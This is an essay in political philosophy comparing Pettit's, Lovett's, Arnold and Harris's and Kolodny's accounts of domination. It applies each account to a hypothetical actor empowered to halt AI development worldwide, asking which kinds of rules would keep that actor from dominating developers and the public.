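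Lovett also appealed to the ordinary meaning of "arbitrary". It sounds odd to call a group's power arbitrary if the group exercises it through a body of law that officials follow closely. This argument matters less because Pettit chose to write "uncontrolled" instead. At most it shows that "arbitrary" was a poor name for what Pettit objects to, which would not weaken his objection.

People can also apply a procedural definition without first agreeing on what is good for everyone. Lovett objects that defining arbitrary power as power that fails to serve the common good would turn a theory of freedom into a theory of the human good in general, although Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend a definition of this kind. Using people's actual preferences instead would require a way to add up preferences that conflict. Rules avoid both problems. In *A Republic of Law* (2016), Lovett bases his account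 of the rule of law on legal positivism, the theory that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as what officials recognise as law, and not on its merits. Similarly, people can establish whether a halting actor follows published conditions even if they completely disagree about whether the conditions are wise.

Lovett's remaining argument is that democracy might well be the best way to reduce domination, but that this conclusion needs evidence and argument. If non-arbitrary power means power under democratic control, democracy reduces domination by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. With Lovett's definition, one could compare a halting actor under elected overseers with one under appointed experts and see which kept its rules better. With Pettit's, the power of the actor under appointed experts would be arbitrary by definition, unless the people had some other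 control over those experts.

This argument is weaker than it looks. By Pettit's definition, people are free of domination when they share equally in control, but the definition does not determine which institutions give them that control. Elections may fail to do so when most voters know nothing about the decisions at stake, and whether they do fail is an empirical question. Lovett's definition also makes a claim true by stipulation, since it implies that people living under effective public rules have no master.

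### Apartheid by the book

That claim has a consequence most people find hard to accept. In 2010 Lovett was willing to say that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and apartheid in South Africa might stop dominating people if the regimes managed "strict adherence to explicit rules and procedures", although they would still be oppressive.

In Blunt's idealised apartheid, the white minority writes down all its discriminatory laws and sets up independent courts that apply them impartially. Black South Africans cannot vote, and the law bars them from many jobs, schools, parks and beaches. But they know exactly what the law allows and can go to court if an official exceeds it, so they can be sure of their position, unlike a slave, who has to watch his master's moods.

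Lovett's concession covers only hypothetical versions of Jim Crow and apartheid, because the actual regimes were far from fully governed by effective public rules. In much of the American South, officials who registered voters could decide which questions to ask black applicants and how strictly to mark the answers. South African police could hold people without trial. Under Lovett's test these practices are domination, as is much else that made life under the two systems frightening.

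According to Blunt, Lovett defended the concession by saying that we should not judge societies by domination alone. Discrimination can be unfair without being domination, and the word will lose its precision if we stretch it to cover every serious injustice. The argument about democracy supported the same conclusion, because if idealised apartheid counted as domination for denying people the vote, democracy would be the opposite of domination simply by definition.

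We can reasonably use more than one concept to explain what is wrong with a society. In the *Republicanism* entry, Lovett gives another example, a community that regulates every detail of its members' lives, always by known and non-arbitrary rules. Its members would have hardly any choices, and most of us would not want to live there, but nobody would be their master. Idealised apartheid is different because Black South Africans would have reason to complain that white South Africans held power over them, as well as that the laws were unfair. A theory of domination should explain the complaint about power.

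Lovett's concession depends on how strictly we read the word "constrained". If the white parliament could change the laws whenever it liked, the laws would constrain every white official but would not reliably constrain white South Africans as a group. The regime would then fail the rule test unless something also limited the parliament. A published procedure for changing the laws is not much of a limit if parliament only has to vote, just as a king who must sign and seal his decrees can still decree anything. So if "constrained" covers the power to make rules, even a perfectly regular apartheid would dominate people for as long as its rulers could rewrite its laws.

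### Power over the rules themselves

Blunt's objection concerns this power to make the rules. He distinguishes two kinds of domination. It is interactional when one agent can interfere arbitrarily with another in their dealings, as a master can with a slave. It is systemic when someone uses arbitrary power to set up the framework in which people deal with each other. Lovett's rules deal well with the interactional kind. If your neighbour owns a large stock of weapons and you have none, a law that police enforce against him takes away most of his power over you. But rules can't protect people from the system that those rules form.

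In one of Blunt's examples, a state has an official religion and bars members of other churches from its best universities. Everyone knows the law, and officials apply it impartially. An admissions officer who turns away a student from the wrong church is not exercising arbitrary power, because she has no choice. Blunt calls her an agent of domination but not a dominating agent. The dominating agents are the people who created the law, which the excluded churches had no way to challenge. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Blunt thinks that people whom the law publicly marks as inferior would fail this test.

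Blunt makes the same point with a robbery. A gunman stops a passer-by and declares a rule that those who hand over their money will live and those who refuse will die. He has brought an accomplice, who will hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots someone who has paid. The rule is public and an independent party enforces it, so the passer-by can plan with reasonable confidence. On Blunt's reading, Lovett has to say that the gunman does not dominate the passer-by. Blunt thinks this is absurd, since the gunman imposed the rule and the accomplice is helping him rob people.

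Lovett could answer, as he does about apartheid, that armed robbery is a grave wrong whether or not it is domination. That reply is harder to accept here, because the passer-by is so plainly in the gunman's power. Lovett could also say that the gunman's power was arbitrary when he chose the rule and stopped being arbitrary once the accomplice was there to enforce it. But the passer-by is no more able to refuse the rule afterwards than before.

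More generally, Lovett resists the idea of systemic domination because he thinks domination needs a dominator. He imagines an island with legal slavery, where one night the owners all realise that owning people is wrong and sail away for good. The slavery law is never repealed, but nobody is left who could interfere with the former slaves, so it makes no sense to say that they are dominated. This seems right, but it does little against Blunt's main cases, where the dominators, white legislators and the gunman, are still present and still benefit from the rules they made.

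McCammon (2015) explains both why rules help and why they may not help enough. In his dissertation, *Re[Public]an Reasons*, he argues that power dominates to the extent that its holders use it in "deliberative isolation", acting only on their own sense of what is best. Suppose a man may harass his neighbour in any way he likes. His society then adopts and reliably enforces a rule that he may put her in the stocks but may not whip her. Although she had no part in making the rule, her position has improved, because he no longer decides alone what will happen to her.

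McCammon adds in his encyclopedia entry that a group can be isolated just as an individual can. Under Jim Crow and apartheid, only white people had a say in the laws, so the laws expressed their sense of how things should be. Rules that make each member answerable to the rest may even strengthen the group's power over outsiders. In a coalition that halts AI development, for example, a rulebook could prevent any one government from exempting a friendly company. The coalition would be more disciplined, but countries outside it would still have no part in its deliberations.

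McCammon's account requires less than Pettit's equal shares in control. A coalition would be less isolated if it had to defend its rules before the people affected and change them when it lost the argument, even if those people had no vote. The account also treats Lovett's test as partly right, since each public constraint takes some decision away from the power-holder. Lovett's revised view of 2022 has a similar emphasis. But someone who accepts McCammon's account cannot treat effective public rules as enough, because those who write the rules remain isolated.

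### The test applied to the halting actor

If the halting actor announces its rules, it meets the requirement of common knowledge, since anyone can read its conditions. The rules are also effective for as long as the actor chooses to follow them. But they do not reliably constrain it, because nothing stops it from rewriting them. In List's terms, the worlds in which it does so are socially possible. Both developers and the people who rely on the actor are therefore dominated, and on Lovett's view the actor's sincere intention to keep its word does not lessen that domination.

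Locked rules seem to provide what announced rules lack, because they constrain the actor however much it wants to break them. They are effective because the software acts only on the published conditions. They are less certain to be common knowledge, because publishing the conditions does not prove that the software applies them. Outsiders would need to inspect the software and have good reason to believe that the actor had destroyed the keys. The software also needs accurate information about each project. If the actor's own staff decided whether a model had passed the safety test, they could favour a friend without changing the software, and the rules would no longer be effective or reliable.

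If locked rules meet all these conditions, the rule test implies that nobody dominates the developers, even if the rules are foolish or unfair. Blunt discusses a very similar case. A legislator lays down the laws of apartheid and then dies, leaving automatons that apply them impartially and that nobody can reprogram. Blunt thinks that no one dominates anyone here, since the legislator is dead, the privileged group has no power over the system, and the machines have no will. He tentatively suggests that the system itself might still dominate people, but he calls the case fanciful and doesn't press it. Unlike the legislator, a halting actor with locked rules survives and may have other powers, but it too would have no power over what the software does.

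Enforced rules come closest to what Lovett had in mind. The conditions are common knowledge, an independent tribunal applies them impartially, and they constrain the actor reliably because the tribunal can disable it for a breach. The actor's power over developers therefore passes the rule test under the existing rules. But the actor and the tribunal can together adopt any rule they like, so their joint power over the rules is as unconstrained as the white parliament's. They could limit that power by publishing binding restrictions on amendments, such as a year's notice and a ban on rules aimed at a particular company, but someone would then have to enforce those restrictions against the tribunal as well.

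Enforced rules protect people who rely on the actor to stop others less well than they protect the laboratories it might stop. If the actor wrongly stops a laboratory, the tribunal can cut the power to the shutdown system and the laboratory can carry on. But if the actor refuses to stop a dangerous project, cutting the power would only ensure that nobody stopped it. The tribunal would have to threaten another punishment that the actor feared enough to do its duty. Without one, the rule that the actor must halt a project *whenever* certain conditions hold would be common knowledge but not effective, and the actor could still sell its protection.

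Controlled rules meet the same conditions as enforced rules, and with the same tribunal they have the same weakness for those who rely on the actor. The equal vote that matters so much to Pettit is not part of the rule test, so it makes no difference by itself. If the electorate could change any rule by majority vote, its power over the rules would need limits, as the tribunal's does. Lovett could still prefer controlled rules, because voters who can replace the judges may keep them honest and make breaches rarer. That would be a prediction about how the institutions would work, and he wanted the case for democracy to rest on such predictions.

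## Lovett's later view: people must be able to ignore the threat

Lovett's first view was weakest on power over the rules themselves, and he has since changed his mind about that power. *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), his general account of republican theory, still gives law the central place, but it defines domination differently and treats the power to make law as a source of domination no matter who holds it.

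### The new definition

Lovett now holds that someone dominates your choice to the extent that he has an "uncontrolled ability to intentionally frustrate" it, as Effert (2024) reports in her review of the book. Frustrating a choice is narrower than interfering with it. Ingham and Lovett (2019) hold in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* that someone can frustrate your choice only if his intervention would lead you to choose differently. A tiny fine for publishing an article counts as interference by Pettit's definition, because it makes the option worse, but it would rarely frustrate the choice, since few writers would drop an article over it.

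Pettit and Lovett now both use the word "uncontrolled", but Lovett does not require that the people subject to the power share equally in controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "any sort of public constraint" might count as suitable. A statute, a court or a settled custom can therefore reduce domination even if the people it protects had no say in it.

Lovett gives two reasons for dropping the word "arbitrary". It can suggest unpredictability or unfairness, and neither is what republicans object to. It also draws attention to how people use their power, whereas republicans object to what they could do with it. An actor that had never halted an AI project would have made no arbitrary decisions, but it could still frustrate every developer's plans.

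He has also dropped the condition that the dominating party must be the more powerful one. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt persuaded him with the case of two equally matched gunslingers. Either could kill the other at will, so Schmidt concludes that each dominates the other. This change doesn't affect the halting actor, which has no equal, but it would matter if two rival powers could each shut down the other's AI projects.

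The book rests on three principles, which MacGilvray (2023) sets out in his review. The non-domination principle holds that those who design laws and institutions should aim above all to reduce domination. The empire of law principle requires law to control all use of coercive force, whether by officials or ordinary citizens. The popular control principle requires public officials to be meaningfully accountable to the people they rule. By these principles, an actor that could halt AI development would have to act under law and answer to people for what it did.

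Lovett bases the third principle on the damage that domination does to people's lives. He argues that it frustrates their plans, makes them insecure, lowers their standing and leads them to spend effort on pleasing the powerful, and that law and popular control are valuable because they reduce these harms. He does not define domination as a lack of democracy, which he had criticised Pettit for doing. Not every official has to face the voters, and Ingham and Lovett think that legal limits, conventions and other forms of oversight will often suit judges, prosecutors and central bankers better.

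### The ignorability test

If any public constraint may help, we need a way to tell when one is strong enough. Ingham and Lovett's test uses the game-theory idea of a player's "type", which here means what the power-holder might want and how badly.

Suppose that A can intervene to stop B from doing something. Let *v* be the value to A of B's not doing it, and let *c* be what he would lose by intervening. If A leaves B alone, she goes ahead and he gets nothing. If he intervenes, she gives up and he gets *v* − *c*. He will therefore intervene if *v* is greater than *c*. The types of A that matter are all those with *v* above *c*, whether or not the actual A is one of them. Laws and other checks raise *c*, so fewer types would gain from intervening, though nearly always some would.

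Ingham and Lovett call these remaining types ignorable if nothing of practical significance would change if it became common knowledge that A is not one of them. They illustrate this with two people who share a house. One of them could hold the other captive, but he would go to prison for years. One can imagine a version of him who wants this enough to accept prison, but nobody arranges their life around that possibility. If it became common knowledge that he was not such a person, everyone would carry on as before, so the law constrains his power sufficiently.

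A slave-owner who wants to stop his slave from doing something has to get out of his chair, cross the lawn and speak to his foreman. Because this is only a trivial inconvenience, the slave has reason to flatter him and plead with him in the hope that he won't bother. She could stop flattering and pleading if it became common knowledge that he never would. She therefore cannot ignore the possible types of owner who would cross the lawn, even if her actual owner is too lazy or too kind to do so.

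The test falls between two extremes. If only the power-holder's actual wishes counted, a mild master would dominate nobody. If every logically possible wish counted, the housemate and almost everyone else would dominate. Ingham and Lovett reject this second view because they want a conception of freedom that people can use to criticise institutions without demanding the impossible. They also compare their test to Pettit's eyeball test. People can look one another in the eye when, by local standards, every type who would deserve fear or deference is ignorable.

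### The husband's veto

The test depends on more than whether the weaker party is afraid, as Ingham and Lovett's example of a marriage under traditional family law shows. The husband may forbid his wife to take a job, but he is gentle, and she is certain that he never would.

Employers do not know her husband as she does. Hiring a woman whose husband can withdraw her from work at any time is a risk, so they have less reason to recruit her. She expects this, so she has less reason to acquire the skills they want. Even if employers did know him as she does, she might not realise it, and would still not train. If she did realise it, the local college might not know that she did, and might not invite her to enrol because it assumed she would see no point.

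If it were common knowledge that the husband would never use his veto, all of these obstacles would disappear. People would then act differently, so the types of husband who would use the veto are not ignorable, and the husband dominates his wife even though she gives those types a probability of zero. If the law lets women decide about their own work, some husbands may still want to stop their wives, but employers can ignore them.

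The example matters for a halting actor with a good reputation. Suppose a laboratory's director knows the people who run the actor and trusts them completely, but the investors, suppliers and recruits she needs are less confident. Trust between the actor and the developers would not be enough, because the power affects everyone who has to plan around it.

### When the power-holder is a group

Ingham and Lovett devised the test partly to answer Simpson's argument that any crowd able to restrain a government could also crush any one person. In their model of a group, two people can stop B only if both contribute, and contributing is a burden to each. Even if both want very much to stop her, both may fail to act because each correctly expects the other not to. Such a group has no ability to frustrate her choice.

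On this view, the Dalit at the well in Simpson's village is safe if everyone believes that everyone has rejected caste. A villager who privately changed his mind would expect no support and would do nothing. If people generally take support for caste norms for granted, the Dalit is dominated, even when the villagers at the well that day would leave him alone. Pettit's answer to Simpson depends on whether the villagers have a plan ready, and Lovett's depends on what they expect of each other, but the two usually give the same result.

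Citizens can control their officials if they want them to obey the law, care enough to vote and protest when officials break it, and expect enough others to join in. Their pressure must also work on every type of official except types that people can ignore, such as one who would not mind losing office and going to prison. Under the old European monarchies, subjects could in principle have revolted together, but they had no means of coordinating, so the threat seldom restrained their kings.

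When a group holds the power, the combination of its members' types has to be ignorable. Ingham and Lovett imagine an employee who will lose her job unless every member of a committee votes to keep her. She may safely ignore the chance that any particular member will vote against her, but not the chance that at least one will. A coalition in which any single government could order a halt would have the same feature. Each government might look harmless on its own, but developers would still have reason to worry about the coalition.

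### Objections, and how remote a threat must be

In *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, Jafarov and Huseynli (2022) argue that the test brings back the idea republicans set out to reject, that freedom depends on the probability of interference. The probability that the gentle husband will stop his wife from working is zero, but the probability that something will stop her, including the employers' reluctance, is high. They accuse Ingham and Lovett of using the zero probability to show that probability is irrelevant, and then relying on the employers to show that she is unfree. Once we include the employers from the start, they say, the wife is unfree because she will probably fail to get a job.

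This is a good point about the example, since it suggests that someone who cares only about the likelihood of obstacles could also condemn the marriage. But it does not refute Ingham and Lovett's claim that domination does not depend on how likely the husband himself is to intervene. The employers also hold back because of his veto, so the remedy is to remove it.

Jafarov and Huseynli's other objection is that a type can be ignorable while the domination continues. Suppose that husbands may legally confine their wives to the house, and one wife is terminally ill and so depressed that she no longer cares whether she goes out. Nobody else cares either. If it became common knowledge that her husband would never confine her, nothing would change, so the test classifies his power as sufficiently constrained even though nothing constrains it.

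A secret power would raise the same difficulty. If nobody knew that an actor could shut down AI projects, nobody would plan around it, and an assurance that no such actor would ever interfere would change nothing. The actor would pass the test because its victims did not know about it. These cases show that ignorability cannot be the definition of sufficient control, although the 2019 paper comes close to using it as one. Effert reports that in the book it is only an indicator of suitable control. On that reading, there has to be a public constraint, and people's behaviour is evidence of whether it is strong enough. The husband and the secret actor are under no such constraint, so their victims' behaviour cannot be evidence that one is strong enough.

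It is harder to say how remote a threat must be before people may disregard it. The test sets no probability threshold and depends instead on whether ruling the threat out would have "significant" practical consequences, which is unclear for many familiar threats. The law forbids burglary, for example, but people still lock their doors and buy insurance. They would save money and trouble if it became common knowledge that nobody in town was willing to burgle a house. If those savings counted as significant, every potential burglar would dominate them. Ingham and Lovett must regard locking the door as an insignificant precaution, because they say that even hardened criminals will ordinarily be ignorable where the rule of law works as it should. Precautions become significant somewhere between a door lock and the slave's constant flattery, but the definition does not settle where.

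The size of the possible loss also matters. A company could reasonably ignore a slight risk that an official will delay its paperwork, but not an equal risk that he will close it down. Local culture matters too, as Ingham and Lovett accept, so a law that is enough in a trusting society might be too weak in a frightened one. Lovett can accept borderline cases because he treats domination as a matter of degree, but they are a bigger problem for anyone who wants the test to certify that a powerful body has stopped dominating people.

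### The power to make law

On Lovett's later view, as on his earlier one, a law that courts and officials reliably apply does not itself dominate anyone. But according to Effert, Lovett regards the power to pass, change or repeal that law as the most vexed problem in republican theory. He thinks this power always involves domination, whether one person or a whole people holds it, because even in a perfect democracy a majority is enough to change the law.

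Ingham and Lovett had left the question open in 2019. They pointed out that no legal system can settle everything in advance and that popular control moves discretion without removing it. Either the people or the legislators must decide whether gambling will be legal, for example. One response was to admit that this discretion dominates. Another was Pettit's, which they illustrated with a case similar to his passport story. A woman gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with a day's notice.

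Three years later they chose the first response. In *Domination and democratic legislation*, Ingham and Lovett (2022) argue that creating a lawmaking authority always creates a new site of domination, however democratic the authority is. They still defend democracy, using a simple model of lawmaking to prove that democratic procedures keep domination as low as it can be if everyone is to be equally free.

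The ignorability test helps explain why majorities are a problem. A majority can take away a liberty with little more effort than voting, much as the slave-owner can get his way by crossing the lawn. People who depend on a particular law follow elections anxiously, pay lobbyists and court politicians to keep it in place. They could stop if it were common knowledge that no majority would ever want to repeal it. In a healthy political culture, some laws are unthinkable. Hardly anyone in a modern democracy, for example, takes precautions against a vote to bring back slavery. Effert notes that Lovett, too, relies on the background political culture to keep some kinds of legislation off the agenda. Majorities therefore dominate people less where more proposals are unthinkable, but on most questions they could decide either way.

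Lovett's later view changes the verdict on apartheid that made the first view hard to accept. On the later view, the white parliament dominated everyone subject to its laws because it could rewrite them, however impartially the courts applied them. The regime also fails the popular control principle, since its rulers did not answer to most of the people they ruled.

A dominating power may still be worth keeping. Lovett thinks the domination involved in law-making can be outweighed under suitable conditions, above all inclusive participation, because a legislature can adapt the law to new circumstances and so reduce domination elsewhere. A parliament that can pass labour laws is a threat to everyone, but it can also protect workers from domination by their employers. Ingham and Lovett describe a balance in which making legislation difficult and rare protects people from law-makers but makes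 the law less flexible.

Lovett also allows goods other than freedom to outweigh domination. MacGilvray collects passages where Lovett concedes this about parenting, political activism and perhaps markets. MacGilvray reads Pettit as giving strict priority to non-domination, and sees these passages as a cautious retreat from that priority. Someone who defends a halting actor because it prevents a catastrophe is appealing to another good, and could admit that the actor adds greatly to domination. But someone who defends it because its power to revise its rules protects people from other tyrants would need evidence that there will be less domination overall.

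On Lovett's later view, announced, enforced and controlled rules all leave some domination in place, because somebody can still change them. Even giving everyone affected an equal vote would not remove it.

### What Pettit and Lovett still disagree about

Pettit thinks that only equally shared control could remove this domination. He and Lovett now differ little in practice, because both want general laws, independent courts and officials who answer to the people. But Pettit thinks that these institutions, if perfected, would leave nothing to complain about, while Lovett thinks that people would still be exposed to the power of a majority.

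The main difficulty concerns people who lose a vote. The friend who keeps the cupboard key is following the instructions of the woman he refuses, but a defeated minority gave the majority no such instructions. Pettit argues that nobody can reasonably demand more than an equal share of control. This may show that the minority has no fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the minority has escaped the majority's power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resting the case on a fair share of control seems to bring a moral judgement into the definition of freedom, which Pettit wanted to avoid.

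A problem with Lovett's position is that if every possible legislature dominates its citizens, the charge of domination no longer singles out bad governments. Ingham and Lovett themselves said in 2019 that a conception of freedom should not be hopelessly demanding. Lovett has to say that a democracy dominates its citizens much less than a dictatorship does. This is plausible, but the important question then becomes how much domination there is and what people get in exchange.

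In *Freedom in the Well-ordered Republic* (2025), his response to the book, Pettit calls Lovett's account of republicanism a fine one but thinks it focuses too exclusively on freedom as a property of choices. He wants it to make room for the freedom of persons, as earlier republicans did. In his view, a well-ordered republic enables its citizens to count equally as free persons in relation to one another and to their government. Lovett answers in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that the language of free choices is better for most purposes, except perhaps rhetorical ones.

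Lovett and Pettit therefore look for domination in different places. Lovett can take a laboratory's decision to train a large model and ask who could frustrate it, then how much that choice matters. Pettit would ask whether the people who run the laboratory, and those who rely on the actor to stop it, still have the standing of free and equal persons. A power over only a few training runs might do little to that standing, but denying people an equal say over a power that reached into their daily lives would damage it, even if the actor never used that power.

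Suppose everyone affected has an equal vote on the halting actor's rules, and a laboratory loses the vote on the size limit for its models. Pettit would say that if the system of control is working properly, nobody dominates the laboratory's staff, and they should regard the result as bad luck. Lovett would say that the majority does dominate them. If he defended the majority's power at all, he would do so by pointing to what the power to change the rules achieves.

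## Two other tests: serving people's interests and not ranking as a superior

For both Pettit and Lovett, whether a power is arbitrary does not depend on whether it benefits people. Suppose the halting actor's rules reliably prevent an AI catastrophe and a tribunal makes it keep them, but the people affected control neither the actor nor the tribunal. Pettit would say they are still dominated, however good the rules are. Samuel Arnold and John Harris think good rules can end the domination, provided something forces the actor to follow them. Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about rank, so he would ask whether the people who run the actor stand above everyone else.

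### Power that has to serve the public

In *What is arbitrary power?*, Arnold and Harris conclude that Pettit "got it right the first time", in 1997, when he held that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track people's interests. They reach this view by rejecting Lovett's early account and Pettit's later one.

Their objection to Lovett uses the rule "expel minority students". If it is public and reliably enforced, this rule constrains officials as well as any other, so Lovett has to say that it removes domination. They expect him to reply, as he did about apartheid, that a rule can be unfair without dominating anyone. They accept that other values matter, but most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice. Saying that a rule removes domination is therefore high praise, and this rule deserves none. The argument works best against republicans who rank non-domination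 that high. Lovett lets other goods outweigh it, and on his later view whoever can make such a rule dominates the students anyway.

Arnold and Harris question how secure anyone's control is on Pettit's account. In his examples, the friend with the cupboard key follows instructions because he values the friendship, and a government responds to its citizens because it fears a revolt. Arnold and Harris point out that the friend might stop caring, and the government might come to think its citizens too timid to revolt. They do not develop the objection, and Pettit has a partial answer. Control that rests on a friend's affection does look like permission, but citizens can show a government that it was wrong to think them timid.

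Arnold and Harris also doubt that control adds much once the laws protect people. Someone might have a say in the laws at home but none in Sweden, where the laws would serve her interests. A follower of Pettit could advise her to stay, because in Sweden she would depend on the kindness of politicians. Arnold and Harris reply that if Swedish law effectively protects her interests, it forbids officials to interfere with her arbitrarily, so she does not need anyone's kindness. This assumes that the law will keep protecting her. Pettit would say that it takes popular control to make politicians keep such laws when they would rather not. Arnold and Harris could answer that something else might make them do so, such as Swedish voters who want the same protection for themselves.

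Their remaining objections concern what control is for. An equal vote is a fair procedure, but it can produce policies that dominate people. Following the political theorist Patchen Markell, they suggest that a lack of control has less to do with domination than with usurpation, a separate injustice in which, roughly, other people take over matters you should have a part in. They think both injustices matter. Usurpation would explain why people might resent a halting actor that served them perfectly, since a few officials would have taken over one of humanity's most important decisions, even if they dominated nobody.

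### Rules that prevent a catastrophe

Arnold and Harris count only the public's interests, meaning what is good for everyone as citizens. A company therefore cannot complain of domination simply because a halt cost it money. Its staff presumably share the public's interest in surviving, and the actor has to serve that interest, not the company's profits.

On this test, an actor that a tribunal forces to follow good rules does not dominate anyone, even though the people affected control neither the actor nor the tribunal. But preventing a catastrophe does not by itself make the rules good. A rule against every AI project, including harmless software for reading X-rays, would prevent the catastrophe but needlessly deprive people of a great deal. A rule that let the actor's allies continue their projects but stopped equally safe projects by everyone else would also fail, although it could pass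 Lovett's early test.

Good rules are not enough to pass this test, because something must also force the actor to serve people's interests. Announced rules fail because the actor could abandon even the best of them. Locked rules would pass at first, if they were good, but interests can change. If researchers invented a much better safety test, software that applied the old one would stop safe projects and let dangerous ones through, and nobody could correct it. Under enforced rules, the actor and the tribunal could still agree to replace good rules with bad ones, so something would have to force the tribunal to serve the public too. Unlike Pettit, Arnold and Harris do not insist that the public do this, but it is hard to think of anyone else who would do it as reliably.

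Lovett objects that a definition of this kind becomes a theory of the good, because once we know what the common good is, there is no separate worry about domination left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the reply that we would still need to ensure that power always follows the common good. This reply correctly distinguishes a promise from a constraint. If two actors applied the same excellent rules and only one was free to drop them, only that one would dominate people. The reply helps less with two equally constrained actors, one bound by good rules and the other by bad ones. Arnold and Harris would say that only the actor with bad rules dominates people, but we could describe what is wrong with it just as well by calling its rules unjust.

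People also disagree about what the common good is, so some of them will experience power exercised in its name as the imposition of someone else's will. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to cure most diseases can both claim to speak for the public. If the danger is real, Arnold and Harris can say that the sceptics are wrong about their own interests and that the actor does not dominate them. But an actor that had misjudged the danger would tell the sceptics the same thing, and they might have no way of telling the difference. Judging by the interests people say they have would give the sceptics more protection, but then an actor could escape the charge of domination by persuading everyone with propaganda.

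To avoid disputes about the good, the philosopher Victoria Costa would define the common good only by contrast with acts that seem wrong on their face, the encyclopedia reports. People are then dominated when someone is able to worsen their choices in ways that common sense regards as immoral. This works well for the people who rely on the actor to stop others, since it would clearly be wrong to demand a country's mineral rights in return for stopping a dangerous project next door. It works less well for developers, whose complaints would mostly be about how large a model may be or how strict a test should be, because common sense gives little guidance on either. Marxists and critical theorists would add that common sense may be a product of domination.

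### Ranking below another person

People under the halting actor may object to something other than bad or insecure rules. Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) centers on "claims against inferiority", which are claims not to rank below another person in a social hierarchy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, one about other people invading our lives and the other about hierarchy, and thinks it is clearer to treat them separately.

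In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny explains that one person can rank below another because of an inequality of power, an inequality of authority (whose commands people generally obey), or a difference in the regard that others show them, such as respect and courtesy. The relationship must be ongoing, and both parties must be individual human beings. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether you are the equal or the inferior of Indonesia or Procter and Gamble. But you can rank below each of several people because of the power they hold together, as a slave does when a whole family owns him.

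A coalition or company that could halt AI development therefore cannot be anyone's superior. The complaint is against the people who run it, such as the ministers on the coalition's council or the directors who order a halt. Kolodny says the same of the state, which is in the end "other people" once officials take off their robes and badges. Pettit agrees that a collective body cannot outrank a person but thinks it can still dominate one. The two views would differ about an actor that spread each decision over hundreds of clerks and replaced them every month. It might be hard to find anyone in it who ranked above the developers, but it could still close their laboratories at will.

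Kolodny's account more easily explains the complaint of people who rely on the actor to stop others. Republicans have to ask whether leaving a dangerous project alone counts as interfering with the people it threatens. For Kolodny, the power to withhold goods is enough to create a hierarchy, even without the power to invade anyone's person or property. Protection from a catastrophe is about as important a good as there could be.

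Inequality of power is not always objectionable on his view. It matters less if it is brief, limited to a few contexts or easy to escape. A power to stop AI development anywhere would be lasting and inescapable, much like the power of the state. In such cases Kolodny relies on conditions about how officials hold and use their power, which Pettit summarises:

- Impersonal reasons must justify the inequality of power, and officials must use their power only to serve such reasons.
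- What officials decide must apply to them as well as to everyone else.
- Officials must answer to citizens for how they use their power, and citizens must not have to answer to officials in the same way.
- Citizens must have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power.

Kolodny thinks these conditions solve a problem that republicans cannot. He argues that the state's power could stop being alien to you only if you gave yourself its commands, which is impossible. But he thinks it can stop being the power of a superior while remaining alien.

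### The conditions applied to the halting actor

Requiring impersonal reasons goes further than requiring that published rules be followed. In one of Kolodny's workplace examples, a boss has good enough business reasons either to fire an employee or to keep him, and offers to keep him if he washes the boss's car. The employee had no right to the job, and the offer gives him an option he would not have had if the boss had simply fired him. Yet the boss wrongs him by using his position for a private purpose. Something similar could happen whenever the halting actor's rules left a case open. An official entitled either to stop a project or to let it continue might let it continue on condition that the laboratory hired his son. The laboratory would have a complaint even though the official had kept every published rule.

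Requiring officials to live under their own rules would also be demanding. An actor that could stop AI development everywhere would very likely have powerful AI of its own, and its projects would have to pass the same tests as everyone else's. It might have a good impersonal reason to exempt them if it needed a stronger system than anyone else's to stop the others. But its staff could then build what they forbade everyone else to build, which is the kind of inequality that Kolodny's condition excludes.

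Equal influence can amount to much less than Pettit's equal share in control. As Pettit reports, Kolodny counts two people as having equal formal influence if their votes would have the same chance of deciding the result, supposing that every pattern of other people's votes was equally likely. Kolodny admits that the supposition is unrealistic. A permanent minority or the voters in a gerrymandered district could have equal influence in this sense and still lose every vote. Equal *informal* influence would be more demanding, because it would require a culture and an economy that strengthened the weak against the strong. Kolodny also leaves open whether equal influence is necessary, so he might conclude that nobody in the halting actor was anyone's superior even if the people affected had no vote.

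### Could officials meet the conditions by choice?

Pettit points out that Kolodny's conditions can be read either as constraints that a constitution forces on officials or as moral ideals that officials ought to follow. He says it is not absolutely clear which Kolodny intends, but thinks voluntary compliance would probably be enough on Kolodny's account.

On Kolodny's account of hierarchy, greater power puts one person below another only if it affects how they relate to each other. It does so if the stronger person uses the power or endorses having it (for example, by accepting gifts meant to placate him), or if the weaker person submits to it by feeling fear or gratitude. Pettit infers that either of them can end the subordination by changing their attitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit says that if her problem is subordination,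 it is enough for Torvald to mean her nothing but well and perhaps regret his power, but republicans would say that she needs a change in the law.

This seems a hasty reading of Kolodny. If Nora's fear or gratitude is enough to make her subordinate, she could rank below Torvald for as long as she felt grateful to him for not using his power, whatever his own attitude. Pettit would say that she could refuse to feel that way, but then her equality would depend on her own strength of character, and she would have herself to blame if she lacked it. He rightly considers this an odd result of Kolodny's view.

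Officials cannot refuse to use their power the way a husband can, since using it is their job. The case for voluntary rules therefore depends on whether officials can choose to meet Kolodny's conditions, and to a large extent they can. The halting actor's staff could resolve to act only for impersonal reasons, put their own projects under the rules, hold a worldwide ballot on the size limit and respect the result. Pettit cites Kolodny's remark that equal influence can rest on powerful people being disposed to respect it, but Pettit would not count such a ballot as control.

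Accountability is harder for an actor to supply by choice. Officials who could stop answering questions as soon as the questions became awkward would probably not be accountable to anyone. If Kolodny means that other people must be able to make officials answer, an actor that has only announced rules fails, and his test is much closer to a republican one than Pettit suggests. If he means only that officials must in fact answer, a conscientious staff could pass, and announced rules might be enough. His test would then be the most lenient of the four towards a well-behaved actor, because Lovett's tests and Arnold and Harris's test all require a constraint.

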